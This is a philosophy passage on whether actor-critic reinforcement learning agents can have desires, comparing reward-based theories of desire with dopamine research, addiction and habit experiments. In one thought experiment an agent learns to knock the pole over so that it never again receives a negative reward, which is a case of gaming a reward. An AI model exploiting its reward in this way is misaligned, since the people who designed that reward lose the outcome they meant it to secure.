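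The last step concerns the reward number, *r*, from which the agent subtracts its estimate to get the error. If it subtracted *r* from the estimate instead, it would raise its estimates of actions that had turned out worse than expected, choose them more often and collect less reward. The order of the subtraction is therefore why a high *r* strengthens the behaviour that led to it. Tan concludes that the agent constitutes *r* as a reward. Given the reward theory, machines of this kind can plausibly have desires.

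### Problems with the argument

The critic in Tan's agent makes a separate estimate for each of the two pushes and passes both to the actor, which chooses the push with the higher estimate more often. Tan argues that the estimates represent average payoffs partly because the actor uses them this way. In the standard actor-critic algorithm, the actor doesn't use the critic's estimates when it chooses, so Tan's agent is closer to one that chooses its actions directly from action-values.

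Tan's error signal also leaves out the value of the next state. With a reward of −1 at a fall and 0 otherwise, an agent that learned only from *r* minus its estimate would learn that the final push before the fall was bad, but nothing about the push that caused the trouble thirty steps earlier, because later estimates would not feed back into earlier ones. The agent would need a reward that rated every push. Tan does describe something like this, in which the critic itself turns the new state of the cart and pole into a number. That moves the reward function into the critic, whereas the standard agent receives its reward from the environment.

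Part of the argument still holds after these corrections. In the standard agent, errors still strengthen and weaken pushes, though through the actor's preferences, so learning still stabilises the balancing. The agent also still needs the critic's estimate to compute the error, and a theory that derives content from use might assign the estimate content for that reason.

The conclusion about desire is harder to defend. In the reward theory's formula, the agent constitutes a state of affairs P as a reward, but Tan's argument leaves P unspecified. If P is that *r* is high, then every actor-critic agent has the same desire, whether it balances poles, plays chess or drives a car. The number *r* would also have to be both what the agent wants and the agent's representation of it. If P is instead that the pole is upright, Tan has to show that the agent's representation of the pole produces the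 reward, but the argument covers only what happens to the reward after it arrives.

A small change to the task would distinguish the two readings. Suppose the designer adds a third action that knocks the pole over but keeps the reward at 0 permanently. An agent that explored enough to find this action could learn to take it, since it would never receive −1 afterwards. Its learning depends on the value of *r*, whatever produces that value. This favours Tan's description, that the agent constitutes *r* as a reward, over the description that it wants the pole upright.

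The test isn't decisive, because animals behave similarly. Shea mentions rats that learn to press a lever for electrical stimulation of the reward centres in their brains, although it doesn't help them survive. Few people would conclude that these rats never wanted food. But we have separate reasons to think that a rat's representation of food contributes to its reward signal, whereas in the standard pole balancer the agent's representation of a fall doesn't contribute to the −1.

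Shea's book also contains two warnings against Tan's use of it. In a note on learning from feedback, he writes that the reinforcement of an organism's behaviour need not depend on the organism's ability to represent the reinforcer. So learning from rewards doesn't show that the learner represents anything as a reward. Shea also limits his account to representations simpler than beliefs and desires, such as those that adjust a person's gait as they walk, and he leaves open how much of it applies to beliefs and desires themselves.

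Other philosophers dispute the account itself. Egan, who reviewed the book, points out that a task function isn't enough for representation, since Shea adds further conditions about correlation and its use. So even if Tan is right that the agent has the function of keeping the pole upright, that alone doesn't mean it represents the pole. In his replies to reviewers, also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea reports two of Egan's deeper objections: that his account has an unacknowledged pragmatic element (roughly, that content depends on the interests of whoever is giving the explanation), and that the contents don't explain anything. If either objection is right, Tan's argument needs a different theory of representation.

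### Where the reward comes from

The standard reward function lies outside the agent, which seems to pose a simple problem for the reward theory, since that theory is about what the agent itself does. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, finds this location unproblematic in machine learning, where a researcher designs the reward. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, give the example of a self-driving car whose designer assigns rewards and penalties so that it learns to reach its destination quickly while obeying traffic laws.

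But the textbook "environment" includes whatever the agent can't change at will, so hunger is part of a hungry animal's environment. Juechems and Summerfield accept that hunger could be treated this way, but find it harder to say the same of nerves before an exam or a vegetarian's convictions, both of which make a hamburger less valuable. Similarly, Khan can't change the evaluation in her orbitofrontal cortex at will, but it is still part of her. So which side of the textbook boundary the reward function falls on doesn't settle whether an agent has desires. It is more useful to ask whether the process that produces the reward uses the agent's own representations, and the answer differs between three kinds of agent.

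In the most common kind of agent, the designer writes the reward into the environment. Juechems and Summerfield use the video game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the agent receives each change in the score as a reward through a dedicated channel. A person playing the game has to see the score and care about it. The agent's score would rise in the same way if it couldn't see the pellets it ate. This kind of agent doesn't meet the reward theory's condition, for the same reason that the standard pole balancer doesn't.

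The second kind of agent learns from a reward model, a separate network that scores outcomes. Designers often train this network on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Unlike a line of code that checks an angle, a reward model has to recognise what it is scoring, and it can be wrong, for example by giving a high score to a confident but false answer, so it is a much better candidate for representing outcomes as good or bad. But these representations belong to the reward model, and the policy that acts has its own. If we count the two networks as one agent, that agent may meet the condition during training. If we count only the policy and its critic, they receive a number from outside, as before. A designer could remove the ambiguity by building the scorer on top of the policy's own network, so that the same internal representation of an outcome both guided action and produced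 the reward.

An agent of the third kind computes its reward from its own internal state. In homeostatically regulated reinforcement learning, a model described by Juechems and Summerfield, the agent tracks several quantities, such as food and water, and has a setpoint, or desired level, for each. The reward for an action is how much it reduces the distance between the current levels and the setpoints. The simplest version uses straight-line distance, so an agent 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16 units from its setpoints. The table shows what a unit of water or food is worth to this agent.

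| Short of water | Short of food | What the agent gets | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 unit of water | 3.16 | 2.24 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 unit of food | 3.16 | 3.00 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 unit of water | 1.00 | 1.41 | −0.41 |

The same amount of water is a strong reward for a thirsty agent and a punishment for one that has had enough. The reward follows from the agent's state and its setpoints, so no outside source has to supply it.

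This design comes closest to satisfying the reward theory. If a faulty gauge made the agent register a shortage of water when it had plenty, water would become rewarding, just as false news of abolition would produce a positive signal in Khan. The agent constitutes a return to balance as a reward, which matches Schroeder's account of hunger. A designer has to choose the setpoints, but evolution chose some of ours, and the reward theory's formula sets no condition on their origin. It is less clear whether a gauge reading is a representation in the full sense, and we would have to apply Shea's conditions case by case to find out.

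Some other agents generate part of their own reward. Juechems and Summerfield describe systems, modeled on play such as a kitten chasing string, that earn extra reward for exploring or for actions with predictable consequences. In most of these systems, the extra reward is added to a reward from the environment, so they only partly explain where reward comes from.

### What corresponds to the reward function in people

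People receive no reward signal from the outside world and have no separate channel for one, a problem Juechems and Summerfield call the reward paradox. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensory observations, so the person must infer their value. One common answer is that evolution has fixed the reward function, with mechanisms that automatically convert certain observations into reward signals. The hypothalamus, for example, signals hunger to dopamine neurons. Juechems and Summerfield accept that such mechanisms exist for basic needs, but they think people also learn new setpoints, such as for financial stability, moral worth and professional status.

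Haas, more cautiously, assumes that minds like ours assign rewards to sensory observations without our being aware of it, and leaves open how they do so. This is enough for her thesis that minds evaluate the world as better or worse as well as describing it, but on the reward theory of desire, we can't tell what a person wants without knowing which representations contribute to the reward signal.

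In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a set of slides for a symposium on philosophy and reinforcement learning, De Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that the usual answers require a reward to be both a simple signal that updates the agent's estimates of value and the target that the agent is ultimately trying to get. In a standard artificial agent, the same number serves as both because the designer made it so. De Font-Reaulx doubts that anything in people serves as both.

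He objects to the view that human reward consists of innate signals from things like food, sex and injury. On that view, science and love are worth pursuing only as ways of getting more of those signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. But people treat such behaviour as a disorder, and on reflection they can resist it. He also objects to the view, which he attributes to Juechems and Summerfield among others, that reward consists in achieving the goals a person has acquired. Acquiring a goal seems to be a kind of learning that already needs a target, which the goal was supposed to provide. This objection seems stronger against goals like proving a theorem than against hunger, where evolution can supply the first setpoints. A defender of Juechems and Summerfield could say that later setpoints develop from these, but would have to explain how.

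De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward signals are evidence about a quantity he calls basic value, which is what the mind is really trying to get. He compares them to signals from the retina, which update our representation of how far away an object is, even though that representation is not about the retina. A reward signal produced by pressing a button would then be misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and a person who knew its source could discount it. He also describes someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. Basic value need not be anything in the outside world. If a man organises his whole life around holiness, we can explain his behaviour even if nothing is holy.

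This would be a serious problem for the reward theory. If reward signals are only evidence about what a person is trying to get, then something can contribute to the signal without being what the person wants, and a reward theorist would be confusing evidence of a desire with the desire itself. The theorist could reply that the calorie count is also a representation, and that Schroeder's formula allows thoughts as well as tastes to contribute to the signal. That reply works fairly well for the doughnut. It works less well for someone who knows that a drug is producing the signal and wants to be rid of the drug, unless a stronger desire, with its own effect on the signal, explains the wish.

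The slides support the proposal mainly with objections to its rivals and the analogy with perception. They cite no experiment that detects basic value separately from the reward signal. They do include the result that ordinary temporal-difference learning can still reach the right estimates from a noisy signal, provided that the signal is correct on average. If the signal is systematically misleading, for example because it tracks sugar when the target is healthy eating, the estimates never become right. This can't happen with the standard pole balancer, because its estimates have no target apart from the reward.

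## Is a desire what rewards an agent or what it predicts will reward it?

In Khan's case, the learning signal was the difference between the reward she received and the reward her brain had predicted. Philosophers who accept the reward theory disagree about which of the two to identify with desire. Arpaly and Schroeder choose received reward, while Pober chooses expected reward and calls the result the Revised Reward Theory.

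On the original theory, to desire P is to constitute P as a reward, so Nora wants tea if her reward system would count tea as a reward when she drank it. On the revised theory, to desire P is "to expect, via the organism's expected reward stream, that P will be rewarding". The expected reward stream is the prediction of reward that the reward system updates as the situation changes. Nora wants tea if that prediction rises when she hears the kettle.

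The revised theory also treats desire as a standing state, but a more complicated one. Suppose Q predicts P, as the sound of the kettle predicts tea. The desire for P is then the state in which representations of Q produce a learning signal because Q predicts P. The agent's brain has to link Q with P. If Nora's brain didn't connect the kettle with tea, her response to the kettle would have nothing to do with wanting tea.

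"Expecting" here refers to the reward system's predictions, not to beliefs. Arpaly and Schroeder distinguish intellectual expectations, which are the contents of beliefs, from visceral ones, which people notice as feelings. Pober adopts the distinction but treats the feeling as only a sign of the reward system's prediction. So on the revised theory, a smoker wants the next cigarette if their reward system predicts a large reward from it, even if they believe it will be disappointing.

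### Marge and Homer

Pober introduces the theory with two cases. Marge has never tasted frog legs, believes she will hate them and finds the thought of them disgusting. At a dinner party she tries them to avoid upsetting her host, loves them, and orders them on later occasions. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child. When he buys one as an adult, his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet.

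On Pober's interpretation, Marge's reward system predicted no reward from frog legs and received one, while Homer's predicted a reward from a Milky Way and received none. If a taste they like counts as 1, Marge's prediction error is 1 − 0 = 1 and Homer's is 0 − 1 = −1. The original theory bases desire on the reward received, so it seems to imply that Marge had wanted frog legs all along and that Homer didn't want the Milky Way. Pober's intuition is that Homer very much wanted the Milky Way and that Marge began to want frog legs only after she had tried them.

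Defenders of the original theory can reply that Marge may always have wanted something like food that tastes of chicken, without knowing that frog legs do, and that Homer wanted a certain taste and falsely believed that the bar would still provide it. On this account, neither of them knew exactly what they wanted. Schroeder's theory allows for this because representations below the level of awareness can contribute to the reward signal.

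Pober accepts that the defender can give this reply and bases the revised theory on other arguments. The reply seems to work better for Homer than for Marge, because people often want a taste they remember and buy the wrong thing to get it. But if the frog legs had tasted like nothing Marge had ever eaten, the defender would have to say that she had always wanted that unknown taste.

The revised theory also has difficult cases. It implies that a newborn who has never fed doesn't yet want milk, unless evolution has supplied the prediction as well as the reward. Khan's desire for the abolition of the death penalty is also harder to explain, because she has never experienced abolition and so can't have learned which events precede it. Pober could say that a favourable poll or committee vote is a cue for her, since it raises the predicted reward. That seems plausible, but she would have to have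 formed the link by reasoning rather than repeated pairing.

### Juice, light and the prediction error

Pober supports the distinction between the two streams with an experiment on monkeys by Schultz and his colleagues. The monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first they pressed both levers erratically, and their dopamine neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Later they pressed only the left lever, and the burst came when the light appeared rather than when the juice arrived.

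*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the standard interpretation of such results to a 1997 paper by Schultz, Dayan and Montague. In those recordings, 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue for one, didn't change their firing at a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward didn't arrive.

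The prediction error from the actor-critic algorithm reproduces this pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1, the critic's step size is 0.5, and γ is 1, so that there is no discounting. Suppose also that the light comes after such a long and irregular wait that the critic's estimate for the time before it stays at 0. There are two errors on each trial:

error at the light = 0 + v(light) − 0

error at the juice = 1 + 0 − v(light)

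| Trial | v(light) at the start | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| After many trials, with no juice | 1 | +1 | −1 |

Before learning, the prediction error occurs entirely when the juice arrives. After learning, it occurs when the light comes on, and the juice produces no error because the light has already raised the prediction to 1. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error at the moment it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The two errors on a trial always add up to the reward the monkey got, because the estimate for the light is added in the first and subtracted in the second.

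The same arithmetic explains what happens when the juice is late. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes a dip in firing when the reward was due and a burst when it arrives. These correspond to an error of −1 followed by one of +1. The dip is smaller than the burst because a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero.

The two theories depend on different columns of this example. The value of the juice on receipt is 1 from the first trial, so on the original theory the monkey wants juice from the beginning. The estimate for the light starts at 0 and rises to 1, so on the revised theory the monkey comes to want juice during training. This assumes that the monkey had never tasted juice. Pober notes that the real monkeys' neurons responded when the monkeys received the juice and not when they drank it, which suggests that the sight of juice was already a cue.

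The trained monkey also shows why a reward theory has to choose between the streams. By the end of training, the light rather than the juice produces the learning signal. Applied without restriction, the learning-based theory's formula implies that the monkey wants the light. The original theory can avoid this by counting only what registers as received reward, and the revised theory can avoid it by treating the light as a sign of the juice. Pober adds that an agent can eventually want a cue for its own sake, but this takes more than the cue predicting a reward.

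The experimental evidence is less settled than the arithmetic suggests. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a 2013 finding that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully predicts, although the standard model implies no prediction error in that case. Some researchers take the climb as a sign of motivation, while others can derive it from the standard model by changing how value grows near the goal. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving to a framework that substantially improves the standard model or abandons it. Pober acknowledges the dispute about which brain structures compute reward but considers it safe to assume that the brain predicts reward in some way. If dopamine neurons turned out to signal something different, such as how noticeable an event is, both theories would need another neural basis for desire.

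### The timing argument

Pober's main argument is about when the two streams change.

1. The most typical effect of a desire is an attempt to get the desired thing, and the attempt has to come before the thing does.
2. Received reward for a thing registers only once the thing has arrived. Expected reward rises as soon as the agent registers that the thing may be coming, as when the light goes on.
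3. So the occurrent desires that move an agent must be activity in the expected reward stream.
4. An occurrent desire is a standing desire that something has activated.
5. So standing desires must also be states of the expected reward stream.

Pober grants that both streams are always active, and uses "activity" to mean a change that a particular object causes in a stream. Without this qualification, a defender of the original theory could point out that the system is always registering some received reward, even while the monkey is reaching for the lever.

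Even so, a defender could accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. In the monkey's case, the light acquired its value because juice was rewarding when the monkey received it. So the monkey might have learned to value the light through its standing desire for juice, while the resulting expectation makes it press the lever. Schroeder already treats action as an effect of desire, so adding a link between the two seems consistent with his view.

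With the extra link, though, Nora would get up to put the kettle on because of an expectation that her desire for tea produced earlier, not because of the desire itself. If her taste for tea had disappeared overnight without her noticing, she would get up in the same way, and the original theory would have to explain this without a desire for tea. The defender could again appeal to a more general desire and a false belief, as with Homer. But then in every such case her expectations would explain what she does, and the desire would be added to fit.

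Pober thinks Arpaly and Schroeder went too far in separating desire from action. They wanted a definition that didn't mention the effects of desire, but they could have defined desires as the typical causes of action without requiring every desire to cause action. Pober thinks the expected reward stream fits that description. This is a reasonable alternative, but it brings motivation back into the account of what desire is, when the original theory's most distinctive claim was that learning alone is essential.

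### Can a desire be a prediction?

Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with expected reward and rejected the idea. A prediction is true or false, and they hold that "desires are neither true nor false". Homer's reward system wrongly predicted a reward, but it seems odd to call his desire for the Milky Way false, even if acting on it disappointed him.

Received reward avoids this problem. According to Schroeder, anything that represents the world must be able to misrepresent it. The received reward stream can't misrepresent how much reward the agent is getting, because something counts as a reward for that agent only by being registered in the stream. So on the original theory, the state that constitutes a desire has no content that could be false.

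The objection relies on the idea of direction of fit. If I believe it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and it rains, my belief is at fault, because it ought to match the world. But if I want it to be sunny and it rains, nothing is wrong with my desire, even though the world doesn't match it. Philosophers call the two directions "mind-to-world" and "world-to-mind", but they disagree about which is which. Pober uses "world-to-mind" for beliefs, while Lauria and Deonna use it for desires. Lauria and Deonna also list direction of fit among the dogmas about desire.

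Pober answers with a distinction from the philosopher Bence Nanay. Intrinsic direction of fit concerns how a representation's content relates to the world, and extrinsic direction of fit concerns what the agent does with the representation. The belief that it will be sunny in Boston and the desire that it be sunny have the same content, a proposition that the weather will make true or false, but the agent uses them differently. If it rains, I should give up the belief, but if I had a machine that controlled the weather, my desire would give me a reason to switch it on. Pober also points out that on Schroeder's own account, beliefs and desires get their contents from the same capacities for representation. So a desire could have the content of a prediction without working as a belief.

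The answer shows that a state can have true or false content and still be a desire. But for the state to be a desire, the agent also has to use it as one. When a Milky Way is less rewarding than predicted, Homer's reward system lowers its prediction for the next one. In the critic, v moves towards what actually happened. By Pober's own test, an agent that revises a state in this way is treating it as a belief.

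Pober could reply that the state resembles both a belief and a desire. The reward system corrects its estimate of how rewarding Milky Ways are, much as a belief is corrected, and in the meantime the estimate moves Homer to buy one, as a desire would. This fits the way people lose interest in things that disappoint them. But the case for calling the state a desire then depends on whether predictions of reward actually move the agent.

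### Blaming addicts

Arpaly and Schroeder hold that people deserve praise or blame for actions that come from their intrinsic desires, depending on whether those desires amount to good or ill will. Addiction is a test of this view. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *In Praise of Desire* compares a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine with one who does so to watch a football match. Most people would blame both, but the first parent a little less. If addicts simply have enormously strong desires for drugs, which outweigh their concern for their children, the theory seems to imply that they are among the worst of people.

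Arpaly and Schroeder avoid this conclusion by arguing that the desire is weaker than the behaviour suggests. On their reading of the neuroscience, addictive drugs make the reward system predict far more reward than the drugs deliver. The excess prediction adds motivational force that is not part of the desire.

A version of the earlier arithmetic shows how this could happen. With ordinary juice, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 and levels off at 1, because the error shrinks as the prediction improves. Suppose a drug acts directly on dopamine and forces an error of 1 with every dose, whatever the estimate. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate rises by 0.5 per dose without levelling off, and reaches 5 after ten doses. If the drug is worth only 1 to the user on receipt, then on the original theory the desire has strength 1 and the other 4 is a malfunction. Dudhabhate and Costa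 mention errors without an upper limit as one possible explanation of dopamine's role in addiction, but say that researchers dispute it.

On the revised theory, desires are located in the expected reward stream, so the desire has a strength of 5 and there is no excess to subtract. Pober concludes that this argument for reducing addicts' blame fails, although other arguments may succeed. Pober takes no position on Arpaly and Schroeder's general theory of blame.

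The reviewer's objection to the argument doesn't rely on the revised theory. Strong desires produced by the reward system draw more and more attention when they go unsatisfied. Cravings are an example of this, so they give no reason to think that the underlying desire is weak. Arpaly and Schroeder also appeal to habit, but the reviewer replies that people can fairly easily overcome purely habitual behaviour, such as a tic, once they notice it, whereas noticing an addiction doesn't weaken it.

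The revised theory allows some ways of excusing addicts. *Excusing addiction* (University of Leeds) argues that addiction can excuse precisely because addictive desires are so strong. Giving in to an immensely strong desire doesn't show the lack of concern for others that giving in to a weak one would. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, also describe a desire for the drug that takes on a life of its own, but they warn against inferring that addicts can't control what they do. People have little control over their perceptual systems either, yet they can control how their perceptions affect their actions.

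The data support the revised theory less directly than they appear to. Pober relies on work by Berridge and Terry Robinson, who don't think that these brain structures compute expected and received reward. Pober describes this in a footnote as translating their findings into a different account of the reward system. If the translation is wrong, addiction may still involve wanting without liking, but it wouldn't be an error in predicting reward.

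### The reward function or the critic

The dispute carries over fairly directly to actor-critic agents. The original theory ties desire to received reward, which in these agents is the number R that the reward function assigns. The revised theory ties desire to expected reward, which the critic estimates. Tan follows the original theory and so looks for the pole balancer's desires in how it treats the reward.

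The revised theory has an advantage here, since the critic is inside the agent and works from the agent's own representation of its state. A standard reward function is outside the agent and doesn't use that representation, which made it a poor fit for the original theory. But the revised theory also requires a link between the cue and the thing the agent wants, which a standard critic lacks. The critic rates the light at 1 because reward follows, and would do the same if the light predicted water, a banana or points in a game, so the rating doesn't specify what the agent is waiting for. Animal brains seem to contain more information than this. Dudhabhate and Costa cite experiments in which dopamine neurons responded when an animal got a reward that differed from the one it expected but was similar in size.

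The critic's estimate also combines how good an outcome is with how likely it is. If juice followed the light only half the time, the estimate for the light would settle around 0.5. But the monkey wouldn't necessarily want juice half as much, just as a patient with a poor prognosis doesn't necessarily want to recover less than one with a good prognosis. The revised theory can account for this by tying the strength of a desire to how rewarding the agent expects P to be if P happens. A critic that stores only a combined estimate for each state can't separate how rewarding P would be from how likely it is.

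If the timing argument rules out the reward function because the reward comes too late to cause the action, it also rules out the critic. In the one-step actor-critic algorithm, the policy selects the action and the critic's estimates are used only afterwards. The critic can affect later choices by changing the policy, but so can the reward. The argument would then leave only the policy as the component that moves the agent before the reward arrives.

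Pober could answer that animals aren't built like this. The argument was about brains, where a cue that raises expected reward may itself help to produce the movement, and Dayan's observation that animals work faster when a cue predicts reward supports this. That seems a fair defence of the revised theory for animals. But the argument then needs a causal claim as well as a claim about timing, because an expectation that exists before an action motivates it only if something in the agent uses the expectation to act.

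Some artificial agents do use their estimates to choose actions. If an agent chooses directly from its action-values, the timing argument supports treating those predictions as its desires. The same is true of the critic's predictions in an agent that chooses by combining state-values with a model of where its actions lead. The revised theory therefore gives different verdicts on the desires of two agents that behave identically, if one chooses by its estimates and the other has a separate policy that learned from them.

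### Are human preferences critic values?

An essay on an online forum about AI alignment proposes that human preferences are largely the output of a critic. On this view, a person's "values" are close to values in reinforcement learning, which are estimates of discounted future reward. The proposal covers abstract values, so someone who values freedom has a critic that responds to the concept of freedom. It also covers intermediate goals, such as finishing one part of a computer program.

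The evidence is suggestive at best. In one experiment, monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to advance information about how much water was coming, even though the information couldn't change the amount. Brain imaging in people shows similar activity for money and for social approval. The essay concedes that the best evidence comes from animals making short, simple predictions. Another difficulty is that a person whose critic responded to the mere thought of freedom could reward themselves by daydreaming. The essay answers that a critic could learn to tell imagining an outcome from having a plan that will produce it.

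One reader objected with the example of heroin. Heroin would strongly excite almost anyone's reward system, but it would be wrong to say that someone who has never taken it, and would refuse it, prefers it. According to the objector, this person doesn't value heroin because of everything they have learned so far, and that is stored in the actor. A researcher who studied only the person's reward circuitry would get their values wrong.

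This is Marge's case with a more dangerous substance, and it is mainly a problem for the original theory. That theory depends on the reward the person would receive from taking heroin, whereas the critic's present estimate may be very low if the person associates heroin with addiction and misery. The original theory also has a defence, because heroin produces its signal chemically, and Schroeder's definition counts only signals that representations help to produce. But this defence would not work for frog legs, or for any other reward that a person would enjoy through the senses.

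The essayist replied similarly. When people think ahead about taking heroin, they predict the withdrawal and the wrecked life as well as the high, and the critic rates those consequences so negatively that they outweigh the high. If the consequences don't occur to them, they predict only that heroin will feel wonderful. Both sides agreed that the critic trains the actor and that much of what people do comes from the actor, but they disagreed about how often the critic also takes part in the decision.

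In the standard actor-critic agent, the critic's predictions never choose actions directly. Suppose the critic suddenly starts assigning a high value to a state that the policy has learned to avoid. The agent will change its behavior only as prediction errors alter its policy, and it will first have to try an action that its policy makes unlikely. If preferences are what an agent would choose, this agent's preferences are in its policy, even while its critic predicts that something else would be better.

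## Does the policy want anything on its own?

In a standard actor-critic agent, only the policy moves the agent, and it keeps choosing actions even after the critic is deleted. If desires are essentially what move us, then this agent's desires should be in its policy. But versions of this action-based theory differ on whether a policy has any desires.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this fails as a definition, because someone can crave a mango without trying to get one, for example when she has run out and doesn't feel like going to the shop. The simple version of the theory therefore relies on dispositions. She desires a mango if she is disposed to act to get one, and she would get one if it were more convenient.

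By this standard, a policy has far too many desires. After its two left pulls, the two-lever agent usually pulls left. Each left pull moves the lever, ends the episode and produces a reward of 1. The agent is disposed to bring about all three, so the simple version implies that it desires all three, and nothing in its two preferences identifies one as the goal. If the designer swaps the rewards and switches learning off, the same policy disposes the agent to get a reward of 0, so the simple version implies that the agent desires that too.

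The simple version also implies that tics are desires, as the example of the woman who stutters shows. A policy that pulls left regardless of the consequences looks more like a stutter than like Janet's craving.

### Beliefs about means, and functions

The more common version, which Michael Smith has defended, requires the agent to be disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring about the outcome. That excludes the woman who stutters, because she doesn't look for ways to stutter.

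The two-lever agent's preferences contain no information about what either lever does, so on the belief version its policy desires nothing. The same is true of a pole balancer's policy, even if the balancer never drops its pole. A large neural network might come to encode the consequences of its actions, but the actor-critic algorithm doesn't require it to.

Dennis Stampe objected to the belief version with the case of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault. His nerves then dispose him to serve that way, though he doesn't want to double fault. A defender can reply that wanting to double fault would mean being disposed to do whatever he believes would cause one. The player isn't disposed to hit the ball into the net or step over the line, which would work just as well. This reply seems fair, but it makes desire depend on a readiness to use many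 different means.

Radioman, who turns on every radio he finds and can't say why, is harder to classify. If he only reaches for the nearest knob, he is like the stutterer. If he would also replace flat batteries and look for a socket, he meets the belief version's condition, but it seems less clear that he doesn't want the radios on. So Quinn's example is most convincing when Radioman's disposition is narrow.

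In Ruth Millikan and David Papineau's version, desires are states whose function is to produce the actions that satisfy them. Something can have a function even when it fails to perform it, as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. Causing double faults isn't the function of the tennis player's belief, and stuttering isn't the function of anything in the woman who stutters. Radioman's quirk presumably has no function. This version escapes the objections from tics and from Radioman better than the other two.

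The function version also applies to a trained policy, if training can supply a function as evolution does. The preference for the left lever exists because left pulls brought a reward of 1, so its function is to get that reward. It keeps this function after the designer swaps the rewards, though it no longer fulfills it. But on this version, whether an agent has a desire depends entirely on its history. If another agent's random starting preferences happened to be exactly the ones the first agent learned, the two would behave identically, but only the first would have a desire.

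The function version doesn't escape Schroeder's objection about habits. A man who moves house may keep reaching for a light switch where the old one was. The habit exists because reaching there used to turn on the light, so by the same reasoning it has the function of turning on the light. But he doesn't want to touch the bare wall, and he may reach for it when he doesn't want the light on.

Arpaly and Schroeder hold that desire requires more than a disposition to act, so Radioman doesn't desire to turn on radios unless his reward system treats that as a reward. In a footnote, Pober raises the case of a modified Radioman, whose reward system produces the right signal when, and only when, he turns on a radio. This modified Radioman closely resembles the two-lever agent while it is still learning. Anyone who denies that he wants the radios on will have the same doubt about the agent.

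### Testing for habits

Psychologists use a test to distinguish a habit from an action that depends on its outcome. They train an animal to work for a food, make the food unattractive in some other setting, and then let the animal work again without giving it any food. If the animal was working because of the food, it should now work less. They withhold the food because otherwise the animal could learn during the test that its work now leads to something nasty.

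In a classic experiment published in 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind regardless of what they did. For each rat, they then paired one of the two foods with an injection that caused nausea, which made the rat dislike that food. In a test with no food on offer, rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than rats averse to the free food. Both groups had learned to press and had been ill, so nausea alone can't explain the difference. The rats must have remembered which food the lever produced and combined that with their new dislike of it. Adams reported in 1982 that after much more training the effect disappeared, and rats kept pressing for a food they had come to dislike.

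We can run the same test on an actor-critic agent. Suppose it can press a lever or rest. Resting ends the episode with no reward. Pressing leads to a state where a pellet is in the tray, and eating it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the critic's step size is 0.5 and the actor's is 1. After training, the agent has a preference of 1 for pressing and −1 for resting, so it presses with a probability of 0.88. The critic's value is 1 for the pellet state and 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.79 for the lever state.

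The designer now places the agent directly in front of full trays and changes the reward for eating to −1. Over three pellets, the critic's estimate for the pellet state falls from 1 to 0, then to −0.5, then to −0.75. The agent hasn't been back to the lever state, so its preferences there haven't changed, and it still presses with probability 0.88. The table shows what happens after its first press in the test.

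| Pellets now punish the agent? | Does a pellet arrive? | Error after the press | New probability of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −0.79 | 0.86 |
| No | No | −0.79 | 0.86 |
| Yes | Yes | −1.47 | 0.84 |
| No | Yes | +0.11 | 0.88 |

Without pellets, the two agents behave identically. Both press a little less because the pellet they predicted doesn't arrive. The change in the pellet's value affects the policy only when the agent presses the lever and reaches the pellet state, because the algorithm subtracts the lever state's value estimate from the pellet state's only at that point. The critic already rates pellets as bad, but neither the actor nor the critic stores the fact that the lever produces them.

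An agent that chooses directly from action-values would also fail, because its estimate for pressing would stay at 0.9 until it pressed again and got a pellet. An agent with a model of where its actions lead would pass. It would predict that pressing leads to a pellet, multiply the critic's −0.75 by 0.9, get about −0.68 for pressing against 0 for resting, and rest on the first trial. So the standard agent behaves like Adams's overtrained rats, however little training it has had.

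### What the standard model leaves out

In 2001 Dayan argued that the standard reinforcement learning model gives an incomplete account of motivation in animals. In that model, motivation is the prediction of future reward, and actions compete on the basis of that prediction. But an animal often has only one natural response to a stimulus, and whether that response is worth making can vary. For example, a rat's natural response to food is to approach and eat it, but whether that is worth doing depends on how hungry the rat is.

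Dayan describes an experiment by Berridge and Schulkin in which rats drank a sugar solution and a salt solution, one flavored bitter and the other sour. The experimenters then induced a strong need for salt, for the first time in the rats' lives, and offered them the two tastes in plain water. The rats preferred the taste that had come with the salt. If an agent's state included a lack of salt, the agent could learn to act differently with and without the need by training in both conditions. But it couldn't do so the first time it needed salt, as the rats did, because its policy would have learned nothing about that state.

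In a second experiment, by Balleine and colleagues, hungry rats learned to perform two actions in sequence to get a food pellet. In a test without pellets, rats that had eaten their fill performed the first action as often as hungry rats did, but the second much less often. So the change in hunger immediately affected only the action closest to the food.

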